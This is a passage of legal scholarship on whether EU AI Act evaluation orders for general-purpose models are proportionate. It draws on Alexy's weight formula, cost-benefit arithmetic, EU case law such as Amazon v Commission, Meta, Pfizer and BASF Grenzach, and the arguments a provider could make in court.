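Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Alexy's formula to the May 2023 draft of the AI Act. They objected that the draft assigned AI systems to risk categories by broad field of use, which could make the rules too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. They proposed estimating risk in specific scenarios, using a method from climate research that combines the source of the danger, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability and the existing safeguards. They considered this especially useful for general-purpose AI, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

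Novelli and colleagues then use the formula to check whether the rules for a category fit the scenario. They score the burden of a category as 16 for a ban, 4 for high risk, 2 for limited risk and 1 for minimal risk, and leave out reliability for simplicity. Their example is software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. A ban (16) interferes with public safety, and they multiply its score by the abstract weight they give public safety (4) to get 64. On the other side is the principle that criminal liability depends on personal guilt. They multiply its abstract weight (4) by its importance in the case (4) to get 16. Dividing 64 by 16 gives 4.

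The ban would fail under Alexy's rule, but Novelli and colleagues accept it because they treat any result between 1 and 4 as proportionate. They want to identify only "grossly disproportionate" rules. That standard comes from British safety law, which requires companies to reduce risks until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final Act's duties for high-risk systems in a similar way. How large the imbalance must be is therefore a separate question from how to measure it, and a test of "manifest imbalance" also leaves the regulator some discretion.

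Novelli and colleagues' lower limit would cause problems if a court applied it to evaluation orders. Without reliabilities, the three cyber orders score 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Only the order to hand over the weights falls within the range. The two lighter orders fall below it, which in Novelli and colleagues' scheme suggests that the rules are too soft. That may help a regulator decide how much protection to aim for, but a provider cannot complain that an order was too mild. Leaving out reliability also removes the provider's best argument, that the evidence of danger is weak.

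Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (August 2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, concentrate on how to measure risk. In their reading of the Act, the legislature first weighs the potential harm of an AI system against its purpose, then weighs how much regulation reduces risk against the burden it places on providers, deployers and regulators. They write about AI systems rather than general-purpose models, but the second comparison suits evaluation duties well. It also includes the time of the regulator's own staff, a burden that is easy to forget.

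Gasiola and colleagues mainly warn that "probability" is ambiguous, which allows what they call "risk hacking", where a company picks whichever interpretation makes its product look safest. If one conversation in 100 million helps somebody commit a serious crime, the risk per conversation is negligible, but a model that handles a billion conversations a year would contribute to about ten such crimes. A company could also count only harms that have already happened, which puts the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack at zero until the first one. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. They also reject using the product of probability and severity as the only measure, partly because it can rate an extreme but unlikely harm as minor.

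### What the information is worth

Economists value a test by how much its result improves decisions, a measure they call the value of information. The following figures are invented.

If a model's release has a 0.1% chance of causing a €100 billion loss, the expected loss is €100 million. If an evaluation detects the danger half the time, and the safeguards that follow remove 60% of the loss, the evaluation's expected benefit is €100 million × 0.5 × 0.6 = €30 million.

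The evaluation costs €2 million. It also has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, which would cost €100 million in delay and unnecessary safeguards. This adds €5 million in expected costs, for a total of €7 million, so the evaluation is worthwhile.

If the chance of the loss is only 0.01%, the benefit falls to €3 million while the cost stays at €7 million, and the evaluation fails the proportionality test. The benefit equals the cost when the chance is about 0.023%, or 1 in 4,300.

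False alarms explain most of the cost, and they also make each alarm less reliable. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, only about one alarm in 100 is genuine. Acting on it still makes sense, because safeguards costing €100 million would prevent an expected loss of about €600 million. At 0.01%, about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, and the same safeguards would prevent an expected loss of only about €60 million. A sensible company would ignore the alarm, so the evaluation would be useless even if it were free. If a more accurate test cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, the total cost would be €3 million and the evaluation would break even.

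The regulator should also compare the evaluation with a policy of requiring safeguards on every model without testing any of them. Suppose those safeguards also cost €100 million and prevent 60% of the loss. The table shows the net benefit of each policy compared with doing nothing.

| Chance of the loss | Test, then act on alarms | Safeguards without a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −€4 million | −€94 million |
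| 0.1% | +€23 million | −€40 million |
| 1% | +€293 million | +€500 million |

Testing is the best policy only in the middle row. When the danger is very unlikely, it is better to do nothing, and when it is likely enough, requiring safeguards for everyone is better than using a test that misses half the dangerous models. The evaluation is most valuable when the regulator is unsure what to do. A provider could therefore challenge a testing order by arguing that the danger is either too unlikely or too likely to justify it, although the second argument would support requiring safeguards instead.

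The same calculation can include the risk of leaked secrets. If the evaluation required a copy of the weights, and there was a 0.1% chance of a leak that cost the provider €10 billion, the expected cost would rise from €7 million to €17 million. At a 0.3% chance, it would be €37 million, more than the benefit. Even these estimates are too low if thieves could use the stolen model to cause the harm that the evaluation was meant to prevent.

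This calculation and Alexy's formula can give different results. Lowering the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 0.01% reversed the result in euros, but both figures might count as "plausible" in the formula, which would then give the same answer for both. The formula's reliability score reflects the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. A regulator can have excellent evidence that a risk is tiny, and the danger may still not justify much intrusion. Alexy's three grades don't measure probability separately, so whoever applies them has to include it when judging how severely safety would suffer without the order.

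The calculation has the opposite weakness, because it needs exact numbers that nobody has. A regulator that cannot tell whether the chance is 0.01% or 0.1% cannot tell whether the order's benefit outweighs its burden. It can still work out the risk at which the two are equal and explain why it thinks the real risk is higher. A provider would have to dispute that explanation. Even if the burden slightly exceeded the benefit, the order would not necessarily be unlawful, since the burden might still not be manifestly out of proportion.

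### Whether rights and risks share a scale

Both methods assume that someone can compare a company's freedom with the public's safety. Critics call the two incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, an article on value conflicts in constitutional law, takes its title from his comparison.

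Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), objected that proportionality analysis is falsely presented as having nothing to do with moral reasoning. On this view, judges avoid asking whether an interference is wrong by asking how intense it is. Webber (2010), in *Proportionality, balancing, and the cult of constitutional rights scholarship*, similarly argued that the principle "conceals more than it reveals", and that courts should reason openly about political and moral questions.

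A serious interference with a company's business scores 4, and so does a serious attack on hospitals. To reflect the difference, a regulator could give human life an abstract weight of 4 and business freedom a weight of 1. But then no evaluation order aimed at a serious danger to life can fail. Even the most intrusive order, based on assumptions that are merely not evidently false, scores 4 / (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1, a tie, and so survives. The choice of abstract weights would decide every such case before the court had heard any evidence about the model, even though it can look like a preliminary detail.

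Alexy answers the general objection by arguing that courts compare how important each thing is from the point of view of the constitution, not the things themselves. This point of view gives them a common standard, and a simple scale is enough to express the result. People may disagree about what the constitution requires, but in his view this is ordinary disagreement, and they can still argue about it rationally.

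He illustrates this with a case in which one of the competing interests was not financial. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A German court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It judged the first insult moderate at most, because the magazine had made similar jokes about other people, including the federal president, so damages for it were disproportionate. It judged the second insult humiliating and therefore as serious as the interference with free expression, and let those damages stand.

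Alexy also rejects the charge that proportionality avoids morality. The number 4 stands for a statement, such as "this interference is serious", which the court must justify, often with moral reasons. In the *Titanic* case, those reasons concerned respect and humiliation. He notes that the Federal Constitutional Court once spent ten pages justifying its assessment of a single interference.

This is a good answer to Tsakyrakis, but it only partly answers Webber. If the argument alone justifies the conclusion, the number adds little, and a reader who sees only the number may not notice that there was an argument. The objection is most serious when an authority publishes scores without reasons. A Commission decision that rated an order "moderate" and the risk "serious" should therefore say what the evaluators would see, how long they would stay, what harm the Commission fears and why it believes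 the evaluation would help prevent that harm.

The provider's burden is easier to measure because it can often be expressed in money. Gasiola and colleagues think that euros can measure interference with property and the freedom to conduct a business, but not with democracy or free expression. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on less tangible harms too, as when the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The lives and security that evaluations are meant to protect are harder to price, but refusing to compare them with money does not help a court that must uphold or annul an order.

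Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, disagrees with both camps and argues that proportionality can survive the challenge. Philosophers say that two options are on a par when neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A sign of parity is that slightly improving one option does not make it the better one. If four weeks of access to an unreleased model seems to balance the cyber risk, few people would say that shortening the access by a day made the order clearly proportionate. The tie in Alexy's formula is probably of this kind, since one grade covers many different burdens. Small changes to such an order are unlikely to settle the dispute, so a provider would do better to seek a change large enough to move the burden into a lower grade, such as on-site testing instead of a copy of the weights.

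## How strictly EU courts would review an evaluation duty

EU judges would rarely redo this weighing. When they review a law, they usually ask only whether the legislature's choice was plainly wrong, but they check the facts, reasons and procedure more closely when they review a Commission decision about one company. A provider's chances therefore depend more on which measure it challenges and which right it relies on than on how heavy its burden is.

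### How a case would reach the courts

A company that receives a binding Commission decision can ask the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts, to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

A company can hardly ever challenge a law directly. In *Plaumann* (1963), a German importer failed to overturn a Commission decision about customs duty on clementines. Since then, a company has had to show that a measure singles it out as clearly as if the measure were addressed to it. No provider could show this for Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to anyone who builds a capable enough model, now or later. The deadline for a direct challenge to the Act also ran out in autumn 2024. A delegated act that lowered the compute threshold would be easier to challenge, because the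 Treaty does not require a company to be singled out by non-legislative rules that take effect without further measures.

The usual way to attack a law is therefore indirect. Under Article 277, a company that challenges a decision can argue that the law it is based on is invalid (a plea of illegality). If the court agrees, it refuses to apply the law in that case and annuls the decision.

A case can also start in a national court. Only the Court of Justice may declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who thinks one may be invalid has to refer the question to it under Article 267. *Digital Rights Ireland* began this way, with challenges brought by an Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria. This route is less likely for Article 55, because the Commission alone supervises providers of these models and national authorities take no decisions that a provider could challenge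 in a national court. The validity of Article 55 might still come up in a private dispute, for example if a customer sued a provider for delivering a model late and the provider blamed the mandatory tests.

A company would most naturally challenge the rules for AI models by contesting a binding decision, but the AI Office began with simple requests for information. In competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, so it cannot ask a court to annul one. Whether a company could do so under the AI Act is more open to argument, because the Act provides for fines in connection with information requests.

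### Amazon's challenge to the Digital Services Act

The closest precedent is *Amazon v Commission* (T-367/23), which the General Court decided on 19 November 2025. It concerned the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms whose strictest duties resemble those of the AI Act.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
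| Can a company above the threshold escape? | No | Yes, if its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Outside checks | Independent audit at the company's expense | External evaluators, under the Code of Practice |
| Access to inside information | Vetted researchers can obtain data | The Commission can evaluate the model itself |

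The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations not based on profiling the user, to publish an archive of their advertisements and to pay a supervisory fee. In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online store as a very large platform. Amazon argued, through a plea of illegality, that the legislature should not have imposed these duties on marketplaces. It did not dispute its user numbers.

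The Commission replied that its decision did not rest on the articles containing the duties, so Amazon could not challenge them in this case. The General Court of the European Union disagreed, because the decision applied the 45-million threshold, which triggers the duties, and the decision would have to be annulled if the threshold provision were unlawful. The Commission has appealed on this point (C-47/26 P), according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the appeal succeeds, a company may have to wait until the Commission enforces a particular duty before challenging it. A model provider might then have to refuse a test and risk a fine before any court would consider whether Article 55 is valid. A provider that received an order under Article 92 could still challenge Article 92 itself, because the order would rest directly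 on it.

#### Whether marketplaces cause systemic risk

Amazon's first argument on the merits was that marketplaces cannot cause systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form a system in which trouble at one can spread to the rest. The General Court of the European Union answered that the DSA concerns risks to society as a whole, which a large enough marketplace can cause on its own.

The Court then used Amazon's own rules as evidence, inferring from Amazon's ban on advertisements that are deceptive or political or that show children in danger that people might try to place them. Amazon's good record did not help it, because effective checks in the past do not rule out future harm while the platform stays that large. Model providers should expect the same treatment. Most leading providers have published frameworks that describe how their models might help someone build a weapon or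 attack a network, and a court would read those documents as an admission that the risk is real.

#### Why a lighter alternative was not enough

The Court applied the test from *UPC Telekabel* and readily found an interference with the freedom to conduct a business. It did not require Amazon to prove that the duties had been costly or disruptive.

The Court was much less generous to the challengers on whether the law was justified. Legislatures have broad discretion in fields that require political, economic and social choices and complex assessments, and the Court counted consumer protection as one of them. It would therefore fault the law only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim. A court would almost certainly apply this standard to Article 55, since the legislature had to predict the risks of a new technology from disputed evidence.

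The most important holding for providers, in paragraph 79, is that the mere availability of a less restrictive measure does not establish a breach of Article 16 of the Charter. Read literally, this almost removes the necessity step for economic legislation. Even if a provider proved that a capability trigger would protect the public as well as the compute threshold does, at a lower cost, Article 55 might still stand. On a narrower reading, judges still consider alternatives but defer to the legislature's view of how well they would work.

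The Court did go on to examine Amazon's three alternatives, and rejected them all:

- Leaving marketplaces out of the strictest rules would have left the risks they cause uncovered.
- Assessing each platform individually, or letting companies rebut a presumption, would have been slower and more expensive for the Commission, which Amazon did not dispute. The Court counted the regulator's time and budget against the alternative.
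- Opening the advertising archive only to researchers and authorities would have kept consumers, journalists and consumer groups from checking advertisements themselves.

The AI Act already includes something like the rebuttable presumption that Amazon wanted in the DSA, so it is easier to defend than the DSA. But a provider that proposed replacing the compute threshold with a case-by-case assessment would get the same reply as Amazon about delay and expense.

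#### Why the cost arguments failed

Amazon argued that the Commission's impact assessment, the study that accompanied its proposal, had underestimated the costs. The General Court of the European Union held in paragraph 93 that the legislature does not need an impact assessment in every case and is not bound by one. Even a badly wrong assessment would not by itself make the law disproportionate. Model providers could object that nobody had properly costed Article 55, because the Commission assessed the AI Act's impact in 2021, before legislators added the duties for general-purpose models. After *Amazon*, that objection would not be enough to show that Article 55 is disproportionate.

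Amazon's other cost arguments failed for lack of evidence. Amazon claimed that recommendations without profiling would hurt small sellers of niche products, but did not explain why customers could not find those products with search filters. It submitted an economic study to support its claim that competitors would copy successful advertisements, but the study relied on research from 1953 and did not define "success", and the archive does not have to include sales figures. Amazon also complained of complex changes to its computer systems, but did not estimate what they would cost.

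As in *Fedesa*, the Court added that the importance of the aim can justify even significant costs. So although it criticised Amazon for providing no figures, it suggested that figures might not have helped. It is unclear what level of cost would be too high, but evaluation costs are unlikely to reach it. The Future Society's estimate for the draft AI Act was at most 1.34% of the investment in a model.

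#### The stricter test for confidential information

Amazon relied on five rights. It lost on all of them, but the Court did not ask the same question each time.

| Right | Did the duties interfere with it? | What the Court asked |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to conduct a business | Yes | Is the law manifestly inappropriate? |
| Property | No, because administrative burdens do not take anything away | Nothing further, though it would have accepted the same justification |
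| Equal treatment | Does not apply | Is the distinction arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate? |
| Freedom of expression | Yes | Did the legislature exceed its broad discretion? |
| Confidentiality, under the right to private life | Yes | Could a less intrusive measure reasonably work as well? |

The equal-treatment row is relevant to the compute threshold. Amazon argued that dangerous goods are more common on small marketplaces, which escape the strictest duties. The Court accepted the size limit because large platforms expose more people to such goods. A provider could similarly complain that an equally capable model trained with less compute escapes Article 55, but it would have to show that the threshold is arbitrary. Showing that the threshold could have been set slightly higher or lower would not be enough.

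An argument from confidentiality is more promising. The General Court of the European Union asked whether the duties to publish the archive and give researchers data interfered with confidentiality only as far as strictly necessary. Under this test, a less restrictive alternative does count if it works equally well. Amazon's argument still failed. The Court noted that public authorities may intrude further into business activities than into private life, and Amazon had not suggested any alternative to researchers' access. The law also protected Amazon's secrets, since a platform can ask for a request to be changed and researchers must show that they can keep data secure. The legislature did not have to list the security measures itself.

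A provider facing a demand for its weights should therefore plead confidentiality as well as the freedom to conduct a business, and propose a specific alternative, such as inspection on its own computers.

#### How firm the precedent is

Lawyers have mostly read the judgment as unfavourable to companies. King and Van Standen (2025) conclude in *Amazon v Commission* that challengers face a very high threshold and need compelling evidence. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, compares the DSA with banking supervision, arguing that both impose preventive duties on companies large enough to cause great harm and that courts review both flexibly because regulators must act under uncertainty. The AI Act fits that description at least as well. Stanescu also warns against reading too much into the judgment, which did not decide every question about what counts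 as a systemic risk.

The judgment is not final either, because Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). The fashion retailer Zalando, which lost a similar case in September 2025, has also appealed (Pingen, 2025, *GC*). The Court of Justice could therefore still tighten the standard, though it has used the words "manifestly inappropriate" when reviewing economic legislation for decades.

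### Suspending an order while the case is pending

Bringing a case does not suspend the decision being challenged. Amazon waited more than 28 months for its judgment. A model would be out of date by then, so a provider would probably apply for interim relief. It would have to show that its case is arguable and that it faces serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge would then weigh the provider's interest against the public's.

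In *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), Amazon asked the General Court of the European Union to suspend two duties imposed on it. The court's president refused to suspend the duty to offer recommendations without profiling, because customers might never choose that option, Amazon could explain its drawbacks to them, and lost sales are financial harm, which money can usually repair. He did suspend the duty to publish the advertising archive, but required Amazon to keep compiling it.

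The Commission won its appeal in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024). The vice-president set the suspension aside because the Commission had never had a chance to answer a submission on confidentiality that decided the outcome. He then considered the application himself and agreed with Amazon on two of the three conditions. Amazon's case was arguable, and publication would cause irreparable harm because nobody could find out who had read the data or what their knowledge had cost Amazon.

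He nevertheless refused the suspension because advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue and the archive did not threaten the company's existence. Winning later would still be useful, since Amazon could then stop adding new advertisements to the archive. A suspension could delay the aims of the DSA for years and would give Amazon an advantage over rivals that had to comply.

A provider challenging most evaluation orders would not get as far as Amazon did, because a test through an API costs money and staff time, and the provider could claim compensation for both. But if it had to hand over a copy of the weights, a later victory could not undo a leak. The vice-president distinguished Amazon's archive from earlier cases in which disclosure would have made an annulment pointless, and an order to hand over weights could be such a case. However, Amazon would have had to publish its data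 to everyone, whereas the weights would go to a few people with a duty of secrecy. The provider would have to show that a leak was reasonably likely, and the public interest in the evaluation would be weightier than that in transparent advertising. A judge might choose a compromise like that of 2023, for example by ordering the provider to preserve the model and prepare secure access without releasing a copy.

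### Why privacy gets stricter protection than business

*Digital Rights Ireland* (C-293/12) shows how differently a case can go when the court reviews strictly. The Court of Justice held that the legislature's discretion depends on the field, the right at stake, how serious the interference is and what it is for. Stored communications data could reveal the habits, movements and contacts of almost everyone in the EU. The Court therefore reduced the legislature's discretion and looked for the limits that the directive lacked:

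- It covered people with no connection to any crime.
- It set no objective rule for when the authorities could use the data, and required no prior approval by a court or independent body.
- It demanded storage for between six months and two years without distinguishing between types of data.
- It did not require companies to keep the data in the EU.

Because of these gaps, the Court annulled the whole directive. Under the standard of *Amazon*, the directive would probably have survived.

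The Charter's text partly explains the difference. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business in accordance with EU and national law, and in *Sky Österreich* the Court inferred from this wording that public authorities may restrict that freedom in many ways. Companies also choose to enter a market and profit from it, while the people whose phone records the directive covered had done nothing to cause the risk. Judges are also better placed to assess a threat to privacy than to redo an economic forecast.

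These are tendencies rather than fixed categories. If an order could close a small company, the interference would be serious whichever right it affected, and the provider could ask for stricter review for that reason. In *Amazon*, however, the General Court cited *Digital Rights Ireland* only for the ordinary definition of proportionality.

An evaluation most resembles *Digital Rights Ireland* if it exposes other people's data. The Commission may request access to the infrastructure on which a model runs, where evaluators might see customers' conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, so a court would probably closely examine who could read the conversations and how long the evaluators kept them. Article 92 does not require a judge to approve an evaluation in advance. The Commission can largely avoid this privacy problem by testing a separate copy of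 the model with no customer data.

### Single decisions

The Commission has less discretion when it decides about one company, and that discretion comes with obligations. In the leading case, the Technical University of Munich bought an electron microscope from Japan and asked for an exemption from customs duty. The exemption depended on whether European manufacturers made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts, followed their advice and refused.

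In *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90, 1991), the Court of Justice held that procedural safeguards become more important the more discretion an authority has. The authority must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned and give adequate reasons. The Commission had met none of these requirements. Nothing showed that its experts knew the fields in which the university would use the microscope, the university had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the reasons given were inadequate. The Court declared the decision invalid without deciding which microscope was better.

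The same approach applies to complex assessments. *Tetra Laval* (2005) concerned a merger that the Commission had blocked. The Court of Justice held that judges must respect the Commission's economic judgement but also check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The EU courts have had to apply such checks to uncertain scientific risks in *Pfizer* and in disputes over chemicals testing.

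#### Demands for information

An evaluation order is above all a demand for information, and competition law has the most developed rules on such demands. In 2020, while investigating Facebook, the Commission ordered the company, now called Meta, to run search terms through the files of certain senior staff and hand over the resulting documents. Meta objected that the terms would catch many irrelevant and private documents. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court rules on protection of private data in competition investigations* (2023), Meta called the order a "fishing expedition".

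In May 2023, the General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to a Commission request for information in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20). As Alessi (2026) summarises the test in a lecture on the case, the Commission must have been able to reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it find out whether the suspected infringement had taken place. On this approach, an evaluation would not become unlawful because it found nothing dangerous.

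The Court also refused to assess the necessity of the request as a whole. Meta had to say which search terms went too far and why. A provider should similarly object to a particular test or form of access, since a general complaint that the Commission has asked for too much is likely to fail.

After Meta applied for interim relief, the Commission made one concession, a new procedure for documents with sensitive personal data. A small number of officials examined them in a virtual data room, with Meta's lawyers present, before any went into the case file. A similar procedure could let evaluators examine model weights under supervision without taking a copy.

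Meta appealed against both judgments in the investigation. One appeal, recorded in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024), challenges the refusal to assess necessity as a whole and the lack of safeguards for personal information in documents that also concern Meta's business. In February 2026 Athanasios Rantos, an Advocate General (an adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court), proposed that the Court of Justice dismiss both appeals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026).

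A competition investigation starts from a suspicion, and the request has to relate to it, but Article 92 also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks without any suspected breach. In that case, the Commission would have to explain how the evaluation might clarify a particular risk, because otherwise the court could not judge whether the request was necessary.

#### The 2026 rulings on digital companies

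Recent cases under the EU's other digital laws fit this pattern. The Commission had designated Meta as a "gatekeeper" for several services under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms. Meta argued that Messenger and Marketplace did not qualify, partly because the Commission had misjudged the user thresholds (Bellissens, 2026, *General Court partially annuls Meta's designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*). On 3 June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation for Messenger but annulled it for Marketplace, which it found the Commission had not adequately justified (Desmarais and Hajdari, 2026). Desmarais and Hajdari call the ruling largely procedural because the Commission had already removed Marketplace's gatekeeper status a year earlier. Apple lost its challenge to gatekeeper status in July (Euronews, 2026, *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules*).

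The Marketplace ruling also shows that a company can win after the contested decision has stopped mattering in practice. Technius, which runs the pornography site Stripchat, similarly asked the General Court to annul its 2023 designation under the DSA although the Commission had since withdrawn it (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). According to the headings of the judgment of 14 October 2026, the company still had an interest in the case (InfoEUROPA, 2026, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*). This matters for AI because a provider will often have replaced the model in question by the time a court rules.

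A successful challenge may change little, however. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Digital Watch's *CJEU annuls DSA fees for Meta and TikTok* describes the annulment as temporary. The Court left the fees in place for a time so that the Commission could adopt the method correctly.

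### Where a provider's best arguments lie

A provider has little chance of overturning Article 55 or the compute threshold by arguing that testing is expensive or that a different rule would have been better. It has a real chance of overturning a particular order, especially one that demands deep access to its model.

A provider's strongest argument would combine confidentiality with a specific alternative, because that brings in the stricter test. The General Court assesses a decision on the facts and law as they stood when the Commission took it, as PwC's *Digital Markets Act* notes about the Marketplace ruling. The provider should therefore send the AI Office its alternative before the order arrives, with evidence that evaluators would learn just as much from it. If the Commission ignores the alternative, the provider can also argue that the Commission did not examine the case carefully.

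A company could also invoke the duty of careful examination to object that the Commission overlooked a recent evaluation of the same model, relied on a cybersecurity expert to decide what a biological test requires, or copied its reasons from an order to another company. Judges can rule on these objections without deciding whether the model is dangerous, so the Commission cannot answer them by pointing to its discretion. A successful objection may only gain the company time, since the Commission can correct the mistake and order the evaluation again, but a better-reasoned order may also be narrower.

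If a provider refuses access and waits for a fine instead of challenging the order within the deadline, the order becomes final. The provider can then no longer dispute the order's lawfulness when it contests the fine.

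## What evidence a regulator needs before it can require evaluations

The Commission orders an evaluation because it does not know what a model can do. A provider can object that, without evidence of danger, the Commission has no grounds for requiring a costly test. The Commission can only reply that the test would supply that evidence.

In disputes over animal feed, petrol and chemicals, the EU courts have required regulators to have real evidence that there might be a risk, but not to prove that there was one. A regulator that had to prove the danger first could never order a first test, and the providers that had tested their models least would be the safest from such orders. A regulator that could act on ignorance alone could order any test of any model.

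### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle lets public authorities take protective measures while scientists are still uncertain about a risk. The EU treaties mention it only under environmental policy, but the courts apply it to health and safety too. The Commission explained how it would use the principle in a communication of 2 February 2000, which is guidance rather than law. An authority must first identify a possible harm and have scientists assess it as fully as the data allow. If they cannot settle how large the risk is, the authority may act, provided that its measures are:

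- proportionate to the level of protection it has chosen
- free of discrimination, and consistent with similar measures it has already taken
- based on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of doing nothing
- open to review when new scientific data appear
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The last condition describes what an evaluation duty does. In the communication, the Commission also noted that for products such as medicines and pesticides, the law requires the company to show that a product is safe before selling it. For other products, it accepted that an authority might sometimes shift the burden of proof to the producer, but not as a general rule. The AI Act shifts part of this burden. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold must present well-founded arguments to have it excluded from the class of models with systemic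 risk, but no provider needs the Commission's approval to release a model.

*Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99, 2002) shows how much uncertainty the courts accept. Farmers gave animals small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant, pass the resistance to bacteria in people and make a related human medicine useless. Pfizer, the only producer, objected that nobody had shown that this happened. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk.

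The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the ban. It held that authorities may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture that nobody has verified scientifically. They need not wait for conclusive proof if the available data adequately support the existence of the risk. They may also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

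In *Afton Chemical* (C-343/09, 2010), the Court of Justice upheld an EU directive's limit on MMT, a petrol additive that contains manganese. The Court required the legislature to identify the possible harm and use the most reliable data and the latest international research to assess the risk. The legislature could restrict the product if the results were inconclusive but real harm was likely should the risk materialise. The directive imposed the limit while the Commission was still developing a method for testing such additives.

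In both cases the EU restricted the product first and left further research for later. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the research but leaves the product on the market, so a provider can hardly demand stronger evidence for this requirement than Pfizer could demand for a ban. Under *Pfizer*, however, the Commission could not justify an order with a scenario that no experiment, incident or expert assessment supports.

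### Compulsory testing of chemicals

The closest legal model for an evaluation order is REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation. Companies register their substances with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which can order further tests if the existing information does not resolve a concern.

BASF Grenzach was the only company that had registered triclosan, an antibacterial used in toothpaste and soap. Dutch and Danish authorities evaluated it, and in September 2014 ECHA ordered three new studies:

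- a laboratory test of how quickly triclosan breaks down in fresh water and sea water
- a study of whether it harms the brain development and reproductive systems of young rats
- a test of whether it disrupts the sexual development of fish.

ECHA also asked for any existing information on how triclosan affects the heart and circulation. BASF appealed to the agency's Board of Appeal, which includes a scientifically qualified member, and then to the EU courts.

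#### The three conditions

ECHA's *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2016) sets out the legal standard for such orders. The agency must show a potential risk to human health and the environment, a need to clarify that risk, and a "realistic possibility" that the information will lead to improved risk management measures. In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA* (T-125/17), the General Court of the European Union confirmed in 2019 that the agency must establish all three. The agency must also show that the ordered test would produce useful information.

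BASF argued that the evidence did not show triclosan to be toxic to the nervous system. The Court called this a false premise, because ECHA only had to show a potential risk and did not have to prove what the study was meant to find out. This is the courts' answer to the circularity problem, and an AI provider that demands proof of danger before a test should expect the same answer.

Once the agency has given its reasons, the burden shifts to the company challenging them. On appeal, BASF had to show an error in ECHA's reasons, and the Board held that a difference of scientific opinion does not by itself make a decision unlawful. BASF often cited studies that supported its view without explaining why ECHA's criticism of them was wrong, and so it lost those points.

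#### Why BASF lost on the three studies

BASF objected to the rat study, arguing that thyroid hormones work differently in rats and humans. ECHA had accepted that there were differences, but triclosan lowered a thyroid hormone in rats, the mechanism could also be relevant to humans, and studies had linked low levels of that hormone in pregnant women to lower IQ in their children. The Court pointed out that animals always differ from humans, so only specific differences could make a study irrelevant. Similarly, a model provider would have to say which feature of a simulated network makes the result irrelevant, since every simulation differs from a real company's network.

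For the fish test, BASF relied on two earlier studies that had found no significant effect. ECHA answered that one of them had used a measuring kit too insensitive to detect even a hundredfold rise in the target protein. That study's negative result therefore did not remove the potential risk.

BASF also thought it unrealistic to test triclosan in water with few particles, because it binds to particles and sewage plants remove most of it. But researchers had found it in large lakes, rivers and coastal waters around the world. BASF then argued that a test in sea water alone would be enough. The Board replied that nobody could predict in which kind of water triclosan would last longer relative to the legal limits, and that testing one kind after the other could delay the assessment by several years. That reasoning would help the AI Office if a provider insisted that the Office always start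 with a cheap test and wait for the result.

#### The request that failed

BASF won on one point, ECHA's request for information on the heart. The request rested on a single study in which researchers injected high doses of triclosan into the abdomens of rats, whereas people absorb much smaller amounts through the skin or mouth. The ECHA Board found this evidence too weak to justify the request. ECHA had argued that handing over existing information was a light burden, but the Board held that a request must be necessary even if the burden is light.

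An AI provider could use this ruling to challenge even a questionnaire. If the Commission's only evidence were one demonstration under conditions no attacker could reproduce, the provider could argue that the request had no adequate basis.

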